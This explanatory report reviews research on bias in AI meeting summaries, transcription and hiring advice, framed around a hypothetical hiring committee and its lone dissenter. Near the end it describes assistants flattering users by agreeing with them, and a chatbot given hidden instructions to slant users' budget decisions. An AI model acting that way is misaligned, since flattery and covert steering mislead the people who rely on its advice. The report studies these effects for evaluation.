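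Dividing the work into stages worked better. In the two-level method, the model first summarises each speech alone, under fixed headings for the issue, position, argument and proposal, with a headline and two or three quotations. It then summarises all the issues together, does the same for the positions, arguments and proposals, and merges the four summaries into one. Because the first stage handles each speech separately, a speech from the middle of the debate can't be overlooked among forty others.

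With the two-level method, all five models represented speakers more evenly across the speaking order, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Middle speakers gained coverage partly because early speakers lost some, which is probably unavoidable in a summary of limited length. The small models represented all speakers very poorly. Phi-4 did so about equally for everyone, so a checker who looked only at the gaps between speakers would have missed the problem.

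Both levels seem to be necessary. When the models summarised each speech and then merged the results in a single step, the Claude models showed no clear improvement, and the small models gave even more weight to the end of the debate. Phi-4's fitted score for the last speaker rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while its score for the middle stayed at 0.08.

Some firms run small models on their own computers to keep recordings private. Abrougui, Lechien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small-Scale LLMs Balance Content Accuracy and Speaker Faithfulness*, tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on French political debates, after adding transcription errors and removing the speaker labels. The better of their two leading systems named every participant in 48.3% of the debates. The other did so in 17.2%, and in another 17% it concentrated on a single participant. Without labels, a model has to infer the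 speakers from what was said, so the missing labels may explain these results as much as the size of the models does.

Talk in a meeting also doesn't divide into neat units as parliamentary speeches do. Danuta's three minutes may consist of a dozen fragments between interruptions, and summarising each fragment alone would lose the argument that connects them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier study in which staged summarising helped with scientific papers, which have a standard structure, but did harm with every other kind of text. A sensible unit for the hiring committee would be everything one member said about one finalist. If the transcript has already credited Danuta's words to Ruth, though, summarising in stages will carry that mistake into the summary.

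### Language and party

Staging did little to reduce the other two disparities in the Parliament study. Speakers of languages with fewer Wikipedia articles, a stand-in for how much text the models had learned from, had lower scores than English speakers. Cunningham and colleagues expected this gap when the model worked from the original languages, but were surprised to find it with the official English translations too. They suggest that the translations may have lost information, since the Parliament often translated through a third language.

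Some of the penalty may also come from errors in the scoring rather than in the summaries. The program compared each reconstruction with the speech in its original language, and the model that did the matching is weaker in less common languages. The sample contained few speeches in the rarest languages, and speaking order had a consistently larger effect than language. The finding is relevant to calls where people speak several languages, but has little bearing on Danuta's case, since she speaks English in the meeting.

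The Claude models represented left-of-centre parties better than others, after allowing for speaking order. The difference was mostly in recall, meaning the summaries included more of what those parties said but did not noticeably distort what the others said. Phi-4 showed the same tilt, but only with staged summarising. Without it, Phi-4 ignored so many speakers that no difference between parties was measurable. A firm that fixes a position effect should then repeat its other tests, because the fix may reveal a bias that was hidden before.

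The study did not test identical speeches with the party labels swapped, so the tilt could come from how the parties argue. One clear proposal is easier to summarise than five qualified points. The study also did not examine race or gender. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) compared life-story interviews with summaries by three small open models and found that the themes shifted with the interviewee's race and gender. The shifts were statistically significant but often small, so some of the models may still be good enough to use.

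### Opinions that few people hold

Even if Danuta speaks first, in English, her objection is also at a disadvantage because nobody else shares it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* measured this disadvantage using a dataset called DeliberationBank. For each of ten questions, on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees, 300 Americans wrote an opinion. Five models produced 750 summaries from samples of these 3,000 opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view on a question, then read a summary of other people's views and rated how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it.

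When language models did the same rating task, their ratings correlated only weakly with people's, at below 0.4 on every dimension. This matters beyond the study because vendors and researchers routinely use one model to grade another's summaries. The team trained a small judge model on 3,600 of the human judgements, and its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with the rest, which is better but still modest. The team used this judge to score summaries by 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

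For the test of minority views, 1,000 new participants gave an opinion on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. Each also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Every model's summaries represented those who said yes less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for the AI question. A gap of 0.08 is equivalent to about two-thirds of a point on the human raters' five-point scale.

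People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the team also had software find the most unusual tenth of the opinions within each camp or topic. The average gap for these was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size did not cause the larger gaps. The two definitions of a minority overlapped by less than 10%. Some participants who were unsure about tariffs felt alone, though many others had written much the same. Someone who argued that tariffs would restart conversations about race was unusual without knowing it. Danuta is in a minority on both counts, because she is outvoted and nobody else shares her reason.

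This result is limited because the gaps come from the trained judge's scores, not from minority participants' own ratings of whether a summary reflected their views. If the judge had learned to give unusual opinions low scores whatever the summary contained, that alone would produce a gap, and the random groups would not reveal the problem. Across all ten questions, the gap for unusual opinions was between 0.031 and 0.040 for all 18 models, from one with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-5. The models may all neglect rare views to the same degree, but a quirk of the judge could also produce such uniform gaps. Having a small panel of dissenters rate the summaries of their own discussions would help show which explanation is right.

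### Why one study found an order effect and the other did not

The DeliberationBank team also looked for a position effect and found none. They had GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarize the first 500 comments and then all 1,000 on each of the two questions, and plotted how well the summary represented each comment against its position in the list. The line fluctuated without a trend.

This contradicts the Parliament study less than it seems to. One of the two models belongs to the GPT-5 family, and GPT-5 had the weakest order effect in the Parliament debates. The team did not repeat the test with the Claude models, which had strong order effects. They were also looking for a steady rise or fall, and the judge's errors could hide a shallow dip in the middle.

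The material probably matters more. Among 1,000 short comments on tariffs, many make the same point, so a summary can represent comment 500 by using comment 12. The comments have no names attached, so it doesn't matter which one the model used. In the Parliament study, a speaker got credit only if the summary connected the point to that speaker. A hiring committee is much more like the Parliament, because another member's comment can't stand in for Danuta's.

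### Newer models

GPT-5 and the Claude 4 models date from 2025, and position effects have weakened since. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Li, Li and colleagues gave models 20 documents and a question that only one document could answer, and moved that document between five positions. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.1 points between its best and worst positions, DeepSeek-V4's by 2.7, and that of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model they tested, by 6.8. Differences were often larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Position had almost no effect on models that reason at length before they answer.

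This is good news for anyone who asks an assistant, "What did Danuta say about the referee?", but it is weaker evidence about summaries. A request for a summary doesn't specify which remarks to look for, so a model that can find Danuta's remark anywhere in the transcript may still leave it out. I don't expect Claude Sonnet 4's successors to show exactly the same dip in their curves, and a buyer at the end of 2026 will probably get a newer model than any these studies tested.

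### Length, instructions and counts

In *Spot the BlindSpots*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tested conversation summaries at a larger scale by having 20 models summarise 2,500 real customer calls. All three work at Observe.AI, which makes call-centre software. Their test, BlindSpot, labels every turn of the call and every statement in the summary on 15 dimensions, such as who spoke, when and in what mood, then compares the proportions. If the customer takes half the turns but gets 70% of the summary, the gap on the speaker dimension is 0.2. The test also records coverage, the share of the call's labels that appear in the summary at all.

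Coverage was about 98% for speakers and for positions in the call. But a call usually has two speakers and a single mention of each is enough, so the figure is weak evidence about a committee of five. The models still gave too much space to the early part of the call. They were worst at keeping events in order, which matters if a summary puts Danuta's objection before the argument she was answering.

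Models that wrote shorter summaries had larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.72 across the 20 models. On average, the summaries were 24 times shorter than the calls. An hour's meeting might run to 9,000 words, so a 200-word summary would be 45 times shorter, a larger reduction than any of the models averaged. Asking for a longer summary is therefore an obvious first step.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues then wrote an instruction that named what the models tended to neglect, and tested it on nine of them. Coverage rose by 3.59 percentage points on average, and by 5.87 for Claude Sonnet 4. Six of the nine also wrote much longer summaries, which could explain much of the gain. Summaries from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini stayed almost the same length, but their coverage still rose by 2.46 and 1.51 points, so the wording itself had some effect. An AI judge gave all nine models lower marks for the improved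 summaries, so a vendor relying on such a judge would have rejected the new instruction.

Another approach is to make the model count opinions before it writes. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) asked models to count the positive and negative reviews in a set and then write a summary that reflected those numbers. They used sets of eight product reviews or 30 political tweets, some evenly split and others divided 75 to 25. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3.1, all now old.

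The gains were modest and uneven. Counting worked best when combined with an instruction to think step by step. With GPT-4o-mini, that combination reduced the share of unfair summaries of product reviews from about 55% to 51%. Telling the same model to "be fair with your output" did not change the share. The smaller Llama model mostly got worse, and in one example it skipped the counting. Summaries were fairest when Huang and colleagues supplied the true counts.

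The chair can easily supply a true count by asking for a show of hands and typing in the result. "Four in favour, one against" would at least stop the assistant from reporting a consensus, but it would not preserve Danuta's reason. Counting serves the proportional standard of fairness, under which the importance of her information makes no difference.

### Merging opinions before writing

In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) summarised film reviews without having the writing model weigh the opinions. One model turns each review into a list of verdicts, such as "script: positive, pacing: negative". A mathematical rule then finds the overall set of verdicts that differs as little as possible from all the reviews taken together, and a language model puts the result into prose.

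This helped weak models a lot. An AI judge scored how well the summaries covered the critics' opinions, out of 10. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 1.45 when it had to combine the reviews itself and 6.89 when it received the merged verdicts. GPT-5's score fell slightly, from 7.03 to 6.88, and its score for showing where critics disagreed fell from 6.66 to 5.13. Aghaebe and colleagues also read the summaries for 50 films and saw a similar pattern, but they had picked films on which the models' results clearly differed.

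The merging rule itself could hide a lone dissenter's view. Suppose the rule picks the verdict with the fewest disagreements, and four committee members are for the finalist and one is against. Only one member disagrees with "for", so the rule picks it before the language model writes anything. A method that helps with mixed film reviews could therefore leave out Danuta's view entirely. A firm that wanted to use it for decisions would have to keep each member's verdict and reason next to the merged verdict.

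### Quoting people instead of rewriting them

A record can also quote members' own statements. This avoids distorted paraphrases, but somebody has to choose which statements to include. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared rules for making that choice. Its main data came from Remesh, a platform where people write opinions and vote on a few of each other's, and software predicts the missing votes. The data covered six questions about protests, each answered by between 105 and 307 Americans.

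One family of rules from the theory of elections guarantees "justified representation". If *n* people choose *k* statements, then in any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve of the same statement, at least one member must approve of something in the final selection. With five committee members and two statements, *n*/*k* is 2.5, so the guarantee protects groups of three or more and does not cover Danuta. With five statements, *n*/*k* is 1, so everyone who approves of any statement will approve of at least one in the record.

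On the divisive questions, rules of this kind left fewer people without a statement they approved of, especially when the selection was limited to two or three. Choosing the most popular statements did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse, since popular statements tend to please the same people. The results for a rule that favoured statements with support across political groups were in between. With longer selections, picking statements that differed from one another could work better than the election rules, and no rule was best on every criterion. Hafid and colleagues got similar results with data from a British online citizens' assembly. They used only votes that people had already cast, so they could not observe whether a better selection changes a discussion.

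Meetings rarely produce votes on individual remarks, and a quotation without its context can mislead as badly as a paraphrase. But a committee of five is small enough for the summary to include every member's view, so nobody has to choose among them. The assistant can use the transcript to propose one sentence per member, including their reason, and each member can correct their own before the vote. Danuta's would read, "I can't support him until we have talked to the second referee, because his former manager told me he left two projects unfinished."

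## Checking how the summary describes people and what it invents

A summary can include Danuta's objection, under the right name, and still weaken it through its wording. "Danuta felt uneasy about the candidate" and "Danuta reported that the candidate had left two projects unfinished" could both summarize the same three minutes of speech, but only the second gives the committee a reason to wait. A reader who sees one summary can't tell whether the assistant would have described a man the same way. Social workers who check AI-written case notes have the same difficulty, and Parker (2026) suggests in *Scribe and prejudice?* that slight but persistent gender bias may be harder for them to spot than a plain error. A swap test gives the checker a second summary to compare.

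### How to run a swap test

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, uses a definition of fairness from earlier work by Kusner and colleagues. For a summary, it amounts to this:

P(summary | the notes, about a woman) = P(summary | the same notes, about a man)

The definition uses probabilities because repeated summaries of the same transcript differ. A fair assistant may describe Danuta and a male colleague differently in a single run, but over many runs it should produce each possible summary equally often for both.

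The checker starts with real notes and changes only names, pronouns, titles and words such as "chairwoman". But replacing every "she" with "he" would change Ruth's and Bea's pronouns as well as Danuta's, and "her" can become either "him" or "his". Steen and Markert avoided these problems by using news articles in which annotators had already marked which words referred to which person. Renaming Danuta "Daniel" makes her sound less Polish as well as male, so a difference in the summaries could come from either change. "Dariusz" would change only the gender, and "Diana" only the apparent nationality.

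Some texts stop making sense after a swap. Rickman discarded notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts because the swapped version would not describe a comparable situation. In a working paper on the same study, Rickman cites other researchers' example of "He is like Gandhi", which nobody should expect to keep its tone when another name replaces Gandhi's. In a meeting transcript, a remark about maternity leave would cause a similar problem. Leaving out such passages keeps the two versions comparable, but the test then can't show how the assistant treats those subjects.

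Next, the assistant summarises each version many times. To see how much of the variation is random, the checker can also compare two batches of summaries of the unchanged transcript. If those batches differ as much as the summaries of the original and swapped transcripts do, the test has found no bias.

The usual first comparison is sentiment, or how positive a text sounds, but the software that scores it can be biased too. Rickman ran three scoring programs on the notes before any model summarised them. One gave identical notes different scores depending on the person's gender, so Rickman dropped it. The other two passed this check but barely agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.09). Longer summaries scored as more positive on one and more negative on the other. Counting words is cruder but easier to interpret. Rickman counted words from four themes, then compared the counts for individual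 words.

At the usual 5% threshold, an unbiased model will fail about one test in 20 by chance, so checking four themes in four models, which takes 16 tests, can produce a false alarm. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if gender had no effect. Rickman used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. T5, a Google model from 2019, used more subjective words for men, with a p-value of 0.035. That p-value ranked fifth of the 16, so the corrected value is 0.035 × 16/5, or about 0.11, and the difference is no longer significant.

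A checker who finds no bias should also make sure the test could have detected it. Steen and Markert told the model Llama-2 13B to focus on the women in each article. Its inclusion bias score rose from 0.04 to 0.71, so their method could detect a biased summariser.

### The long-term care study

Rickman's notes came from a London council's records for 2010 to 2020, in which social workers described the needs of older people receiving care. Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, corrected the spelling and then wrote the swapped versions. A program discarded any pair whose two versions differed in the number or length of their sentences, ignoring the gendered words. This left 617 pairs, 361 based on notes about women and 256 on notes about men.

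Four models summarised both versions of each note at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. The models were Llama 3 itself, Google's Gemma, and two from 2019, T5 and Meta's BART. The table shows how often words from each theme appeared in the summaries by the two newer models. The male and female versions of the notes contained these words equally often.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
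|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used 5% more words about physical health, 8% more about mental health and 10% more about appearance for men than for women. All three differences remained significant after the correction. Llama 3 showed no significant difference in any theme, in any single word or in sentiment.

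The average differences are modest, but some individual pairs differ a lot. Gemma listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 when summarising one man's notes, but mentioned only "health complications" when the same notes were about a woman. It described another man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, while the matching woman was "independent and able to maintain her personal care". The word "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women. Gemma was also more likely to open a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing him, so "text" appeared 5,042 times in summaries about women and 2,726 times in those about men.

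These differences came mainly from omissions. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were absent from the original notes and found only 18 invented diagnoses, 11 for women and seven for men.

Both sentiment programs rated Gemma's summaries as more negative about men. In social care this could benefit men, because councils allocate services according to need and a bleaker description suggests greater need. In a hiring committee, a bleaker description would hurt the candidate. A checker therefore has to decide how a difference affects the person before calling it an advantage.

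The theme counts pool six summaries of each note, and words from the same note are not independent, so the tests probably overstate how certain the results are. Chance is still an unlikely explanation. For single words, Rickman also required a second test that allowed for differences between notes, and the working paper reports the same pattern in about 400 synthetic notes, with significant differences for Gemma and none for Llama 3.

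Significance tests can also miss differences that matter. BART used the word "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, which could easily be chance. But in one pair, it added a sentence to only the woman's summary, saying that she continued to make unwise decisions about her care. A care manager who read that might act on it. Checkers should count words and also read the pairs that differ most.

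LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports that over half of English councils use language models to support social workers. Rickman tested small 2024 versions of Gemma and Llama 3 on notes of at most 500 words, far shorter than a meeting transcript. Rickman did not test the products those councils use, or whether the summaries changed anyone's care. The contrast between the two models is more useful to a buyer than either result alone, because one model's result is a poor guide to another's. The task matters too. Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it wrote summaries based on Wikipedia.

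### Bias that a swap test misses

Comparing summaries of real men with summaries of real women is easier than swapping, but the source material can mislead the checker, as it did when Steen and Markert tested toy summarisers. Only 14% of the gendered words in their sports stories referred to women, against 49% in family stories, so a summariser that favoured sport appeared to favour men.

The same problem appears in a study of university science and engineering classes. *A Fairness Analysis of Human and AI-Generated Student Reflection Summaries* (Baghel, Lekshmi Narayanan and Yoder, 2024) identified topics that were more common in male or female students' reflections on their classes, then checked which topics the summaries kept. AI summaries that rewrote the reflections favoured the male students, giving too much space to men's comments about teaching and too little to women's comments about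 particular concepts. AI summaries that only selected existing sentences showed no clear bias, and neither did summaries written by people.

The study did not swap any details in the reflections, so the models may have favoured certain topics without any information about gender. But the source material can't be the whole explanation, because people summarised reflections from the same classes without a clear bias. Whatever the cause, the effect on the women whose concerns were left out is much the same.

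A swap test might well have missed this bias. Students write about their classes in the first person, so a reflection may contain no name or gendered pronoun to change. Much of a meeting transcript is similar, since Danuta says "I" and only the speaker label and her colleagues' remarks reveal her gender. If the assistant gives less weight to hesitant phrasing, and she hesitates more because she is speaking her second language, changing her name won't remove the disadvantage. Finding no difference after a swap therefore rules out only an effect of the name and pronouns. To look for other effects, the checker can rewrite Danuta's remarks in Hal's style, keeping the content the same, and run the comparison again.

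### Testing the hiring committee's notes

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a checker generates 100 summaries of the committee's transcript with Danuta's own name and 100 with it replaced by "Dariusz". The checker compares ten features, such as whether the summary gives the reason for the objection, and whether it presents the objection as a feeling ("was uneasy", "worried") or as a statement ("reported", "pointed out"). *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, describes a study of similar word choices, in which GPT-3.5 wrote recommendation letters with more words for assertiveness and achievement when the subject was a man.

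The assistant presents the objection as a feeling in 46 of Danuta's summaries and 31 of Dariusz's, and the other nine features show no clear difference. On its own, this difference has a p-value of about 0.03. Because this is the smallest of the ten p-values, the correction multiplies it by ten, to about 0.3. The checker has reason to investigate further but can't yet conclude that the assistant describes the two people differently.

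The follow-up should test only this feature, on other meetings. Suppose the checker replaces one woman's name with a man's in each of 40 more transcripts and compares the summaries of the two versions. Feeling words are more common in the summary of the female version for 27 transcripts, more common in that of the male version for nine, and equally common for four. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in 1,000. This is good evidence that the assistant words women's contributions differently. A thousand more summaries of the first meeting could not have shown this, because they would all depend on one transcript.

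### Text that nobody spoke

A swap test compares two descriptions of the same remarks, but an assistant can also record remarks that nobody made. Like language models, speech recognisers such as Whisper produce text one fragment at a time, and they can add plausible words when the audio contains no recognisable speech.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran 13,140 short clips through Whisper in spring 2023. The clips came from interviews with people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, and people without it. Whisper invented phrases or whole sentences in 1.4% of the clips. In one, a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he "killed a number of people". In others it invented relatives, illnesses and a website address. The team judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful, because they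 included things such as violence, false facts about people or a false claim to authority.

The inventions were more common in clips with a larger share of silence, so people with aphasia, who often pause for longer, had more of them. The study did not test whether second-language speakers' pauses have the same effect.

Koenecke and colleagues found the inventions by transcribing each clip twice. Words that someone had spoken usually came out the same both times, while invented text changed. After a remark about bread and peanut butter, one run added text about a mixing bowl of softened butter and the other added text about an egg wash. A firm can do the same with its own recordings if the product lets it transcribe them twice. The method misses any invention that is identical in both runs, so the 1.4% figure may be an underestimate for that version of Whisper. The figure is probably too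 high for current products used by people without a speech disorder.

Rates are much higher on recordings that contain no speech, where any text is an invention. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a finding by Barański and colleagues that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for the same model on its own test set. The gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on the sounds and settings. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four other recognisers produced text for 25% to 36% of noise recordings.

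These figures matter most when people are still arriving or the committee is silently reading a CV. They aren't rates for a meeting as a whole, where somebody is usually talking.

Developers can reduce the problem. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal signals while it ran, which cut their rate from 86.9% to 27.3% with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes a simpler approach, in which software searches for the phrases that Whisper most often invents and deletes them. This would catch "Thank you for watching" but not an invented "I agree" attributed to Danuta.

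Invented text barely changes the word error rate. In a 9,000-word meeting, an invented sentence of 12 words adds only 0.13 percentage points. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends reporting a separate rate for invented text. A checker can look for it efficiently by listening to the long pauses first.

A transcript can also depart from the audio in ways that people welcome. Mei and colleagues showed six people with aphasia several versions of a halting sentence, from word-for-word to fully tidied. All six preferred the version without fillers, false starts and repetitions, and agreed that it best reflected what they had meant to say. The sample is small, and a speech therapist tracking a patient's recovery might want every stumble recorded. For minutes, the firm should at least tidy everyone's speech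 to the same degree, so that Danuta doesn't look less certain than colleagues whose hesitations the software removed.

A summarising model can invent details, and these may be biased even when its choice of content is not. Steen and Markert tested seven summarisers on news articles with swapped names. All seven included men and women about equally often, with inclusion bias scores between 0.00 and 0.04. But the people they invented were mostly men, by 1,465 to 212 in one version of BART. Some were politicians from the period of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, who presumably appeared in the models' training data. The same version of BART described someone as the "first woman" or "first female" in a post 23 times, and as the "first man" only once. Anyone checking a meeting summary should compare every name, title and biographical detail in it with the transcript.

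### Errors and private remarks in official records

The best accounts of such errors in working records come from British social care, where 85 councils were using one transcription tool in 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers. Oliver Bruff of the institute describes what they reported in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a CELCIS webinar. One tool added signs of suicidal thoughts to the record of a conversation in which nobody had mentioned them. The social worker noticed and deleted the passage. Other records contained the wrong people's names, and one social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific".

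These are anecdotes, and Bruff says it is hard to know how often such errors occur, because councils have mostly measured how much time the tools save. The social workers interviewed varied widely in how carefully they checked records. Some skimmed a record for two minutes, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. None reported leaving errors in their own records, but several had seen possible AI errors in colleagues' work. Handwritten notes have mistakes too, and Parker acknowledges that a carefully used tool may match or beat the notes of an overstretched social worker.

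Wrong descriptions can be as serious as invented facts. Sleep, Maitra and colleagues (2025), in *AI is being used in social services*, describe a case from Victoria, Australia, in which a child protection worker used ChatGPT to draft documents. ChatGPT described a doll that someone had used for sexual purposes as an "age-appropriate toy". The doll was real, so a check only for invented objects would have missed the error, which hid evidence of harm. The state's information commissioner then banned generative AI in child protection work.

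An accurate record can still contain things that don't belong in it. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes a social worker who had seen a child's file that included someone talking about their cat. In a hiring committee, Hal might mention a hospital appointment before the meeting starts, and everyone who receives the minutes would then read about his health. One of the lawyers Bussewitz interviewed won't discuss anything substantive until the notetaker is off. Switching it off protects private remarks, but the most delicate part of a hiring meeting is often the decision itself. If the chair switches the assistant off for that part, Danuta's objection would go unrecorded unless somebody writes down each member's position and reason by hand.

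Guesses about feelings and motives are harder to catch, because they often sound reasonable. "Danuta was reluctant to back the favourite" attributes a feeling to her that she never mentioned, and might make her seem stubborn to a reader. "Danuta asked the committee to speak to the second referee first" records what she did. A firm can tell the assistant to attribute a feeling or motive to someone only if that person stated it. The checker can then count how often the assistant breaks this rule for Danuta and for Dariusz.

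## Checking what the AI's own suggestions favour

Colin can also ask the assistant which finalist to appoint, request a ranking, or have it draft the letter to the candidate who lost. The checker can't compare this kind of output with a recording, so they have to extend the swap test to every detail of the request that shouldn't affect the answer.

### How a slant enters

Language models learn which words often appear together, including the words people use about men, women and ethnic groups. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compared résumé summaries that models wrote under different names. In one pair, GPT-4o-mini matched a background in technology assessment to an "innovative" workplace under one name and a "communicative" one under another. A program that rates how strongly a text presents someone as taking charge gave the first 0.97 and the second 0.06. The paper chose such examples for their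 large gaps, and the small difference in wording hardly justifies such different scores. Still, a committee would see only one of the summaries, so it couldn't notice that the wording changed with the name.

A model's associations can affect whom it picks as well as how it describes people. Human Resources Director's *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (2026) cites a résumé-screening study of three models and nine occupations, in which the models selected men's and women's names at equal rates in only 37% of 27 tests. Models can also have preferences unrelated to identity. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that this preference held regardless of the candidate's quality. *BiasLab* (2026) found that models leaned consistently to one side on contested workplace questions, such as remote work and gaps in employment. They also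 uniformly preferred AI-assisted hiring, so a firm that asks a chatbot whether to use AI in recruitment is likely to be advised to do so.

An assistant may also agree with whoever asks, partly because developers train models on users' ratings and people like agreement. In experiments described in The Transmitter, people trusted flattering models more and often called them "objective" or "fair", even when the models only repeated what those people already thought. In the hiring meeting, Colin types the requests. The four members who support the favourite also speak for 57 of the 60 minutes, so nearly all the discussion the model receives comes from one side.

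The choice of options also matters. Colin's question offers two finalists and leaves out Danuta's proposal to wait. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova, 2024) argues that even a candidate nobody can appoint may affect the answer. Suppose a third candidate, who has withdrawn, was better than the favourite in every respect but better than the other finalist in only some. Mentioning the third candidate can push a decision-maker towards the favourite, although it adds no information about either finalist. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and human recruiters show it too.

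### The wording of the request

Two people can ask for the same document and get different drafts because they phrase the request differently. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two ways. One rewrite had more of the features that linguists associate with women's language, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and adjectives like "lovely". The other was more direct. GPT-4 and three smaller models (versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral) then answered both rewrites.

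The hedged requests generally got plainer, less formal replies, but the differences were small. When Van Koevering and Field repeated the experiment, the job applications read at a US school grade level of about 13.7 for direct requests and 13.3 for hedged ones. According to the abstract, replies to hedged requests were also shorter, but length did not differ significantly in the repeat. The repeat added an instruction to each request to sign off with a man's or a woman's name, and the name made no significant difference. A swap test that changed only names would therefore have missed the effect of wording.

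The models might simply have copied the style of the request. Van Koevering and Field argue against this because the complexity of the request never explained more than about 34% of the variation in the complexity of the replies. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because replies vary for many reasons and the gap between replies to hedged and direct requests is only a small part of that variation. Copying could explain most of the gap and still explain little of the total. In their other analysis, which is more convincing, hedges and similar features carried over into the replies accounted for only part of the difference, and only on some measures.

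The rewriting may also have exaggerated the effect. Human raters scored the hedged requests 3.35 out of 5 for realism and the direct ones 4.33. In one example, the reply to a hedged request began with "I'd be happy to help", which could lower the formality score without making the email itself less formal.

It is unclear whether plainer text harms the sender. Van Koevering told Human Resources Director that an AI judge, asked which text seemed more authoritative and competent, chose the output for male-associated requests "most of the time". But in the paper, GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of documents and rated the two authors equally competent in 67 of them. It preferred the direct version in 25 pairs and the hedged one in 11. Plain language usually suits minutes, though it might count against someone in a job application.

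### Whether people follow slanted advice

The most relevant experiment on hiring is *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), in which 528 Americans screened résumés for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, they had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Four of the men were equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth man was clearly unsuitable. Anyone who rejected him had to choose two men from one group and one from the other, and the experimenters recorded which group had two men chosen.

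Participants first chose without advice, then saw recommendations from what they believed was an AI. In fact, the experimenters had set the recommendations, and they based the "moderate" slant towards white candidates on how three real models ranked résumés. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| Slant of the recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
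|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate, against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe, towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe, against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI's recommendations were moderately slanted, people reproduced the slant almost exactly. They resisted a little when the AI recommended only one group. The results for low-status jobs were similar.

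The four candidates were equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing someone worse. A participant who had four minutes and no preference could reasonably use the recommendation to break a tie. The hiring committee has a fact that distinguishes the finalists, so it might resist a bad suggestion more often if it discusses that fact. Wilson and colleagues also discarded about a third of the 2,300 trials, some because participants picked the unsuitable candidate and others because of an error in the recommendations shown to the first participants.

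Evidence from a working recruitment platform is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters who searched a CV database by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than those from AI matching alone. The lists became fairer still when the recruiters deliberated more. Professionals with more time may therefore do better than the participants in the résumé experiment.

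Talking to a slanted chatbot also changes people's decisions. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 299 Democrats and Republicans divided a city's money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each participant proposed a split, discussed it with a version of GPT-3.5, and made a final choice. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

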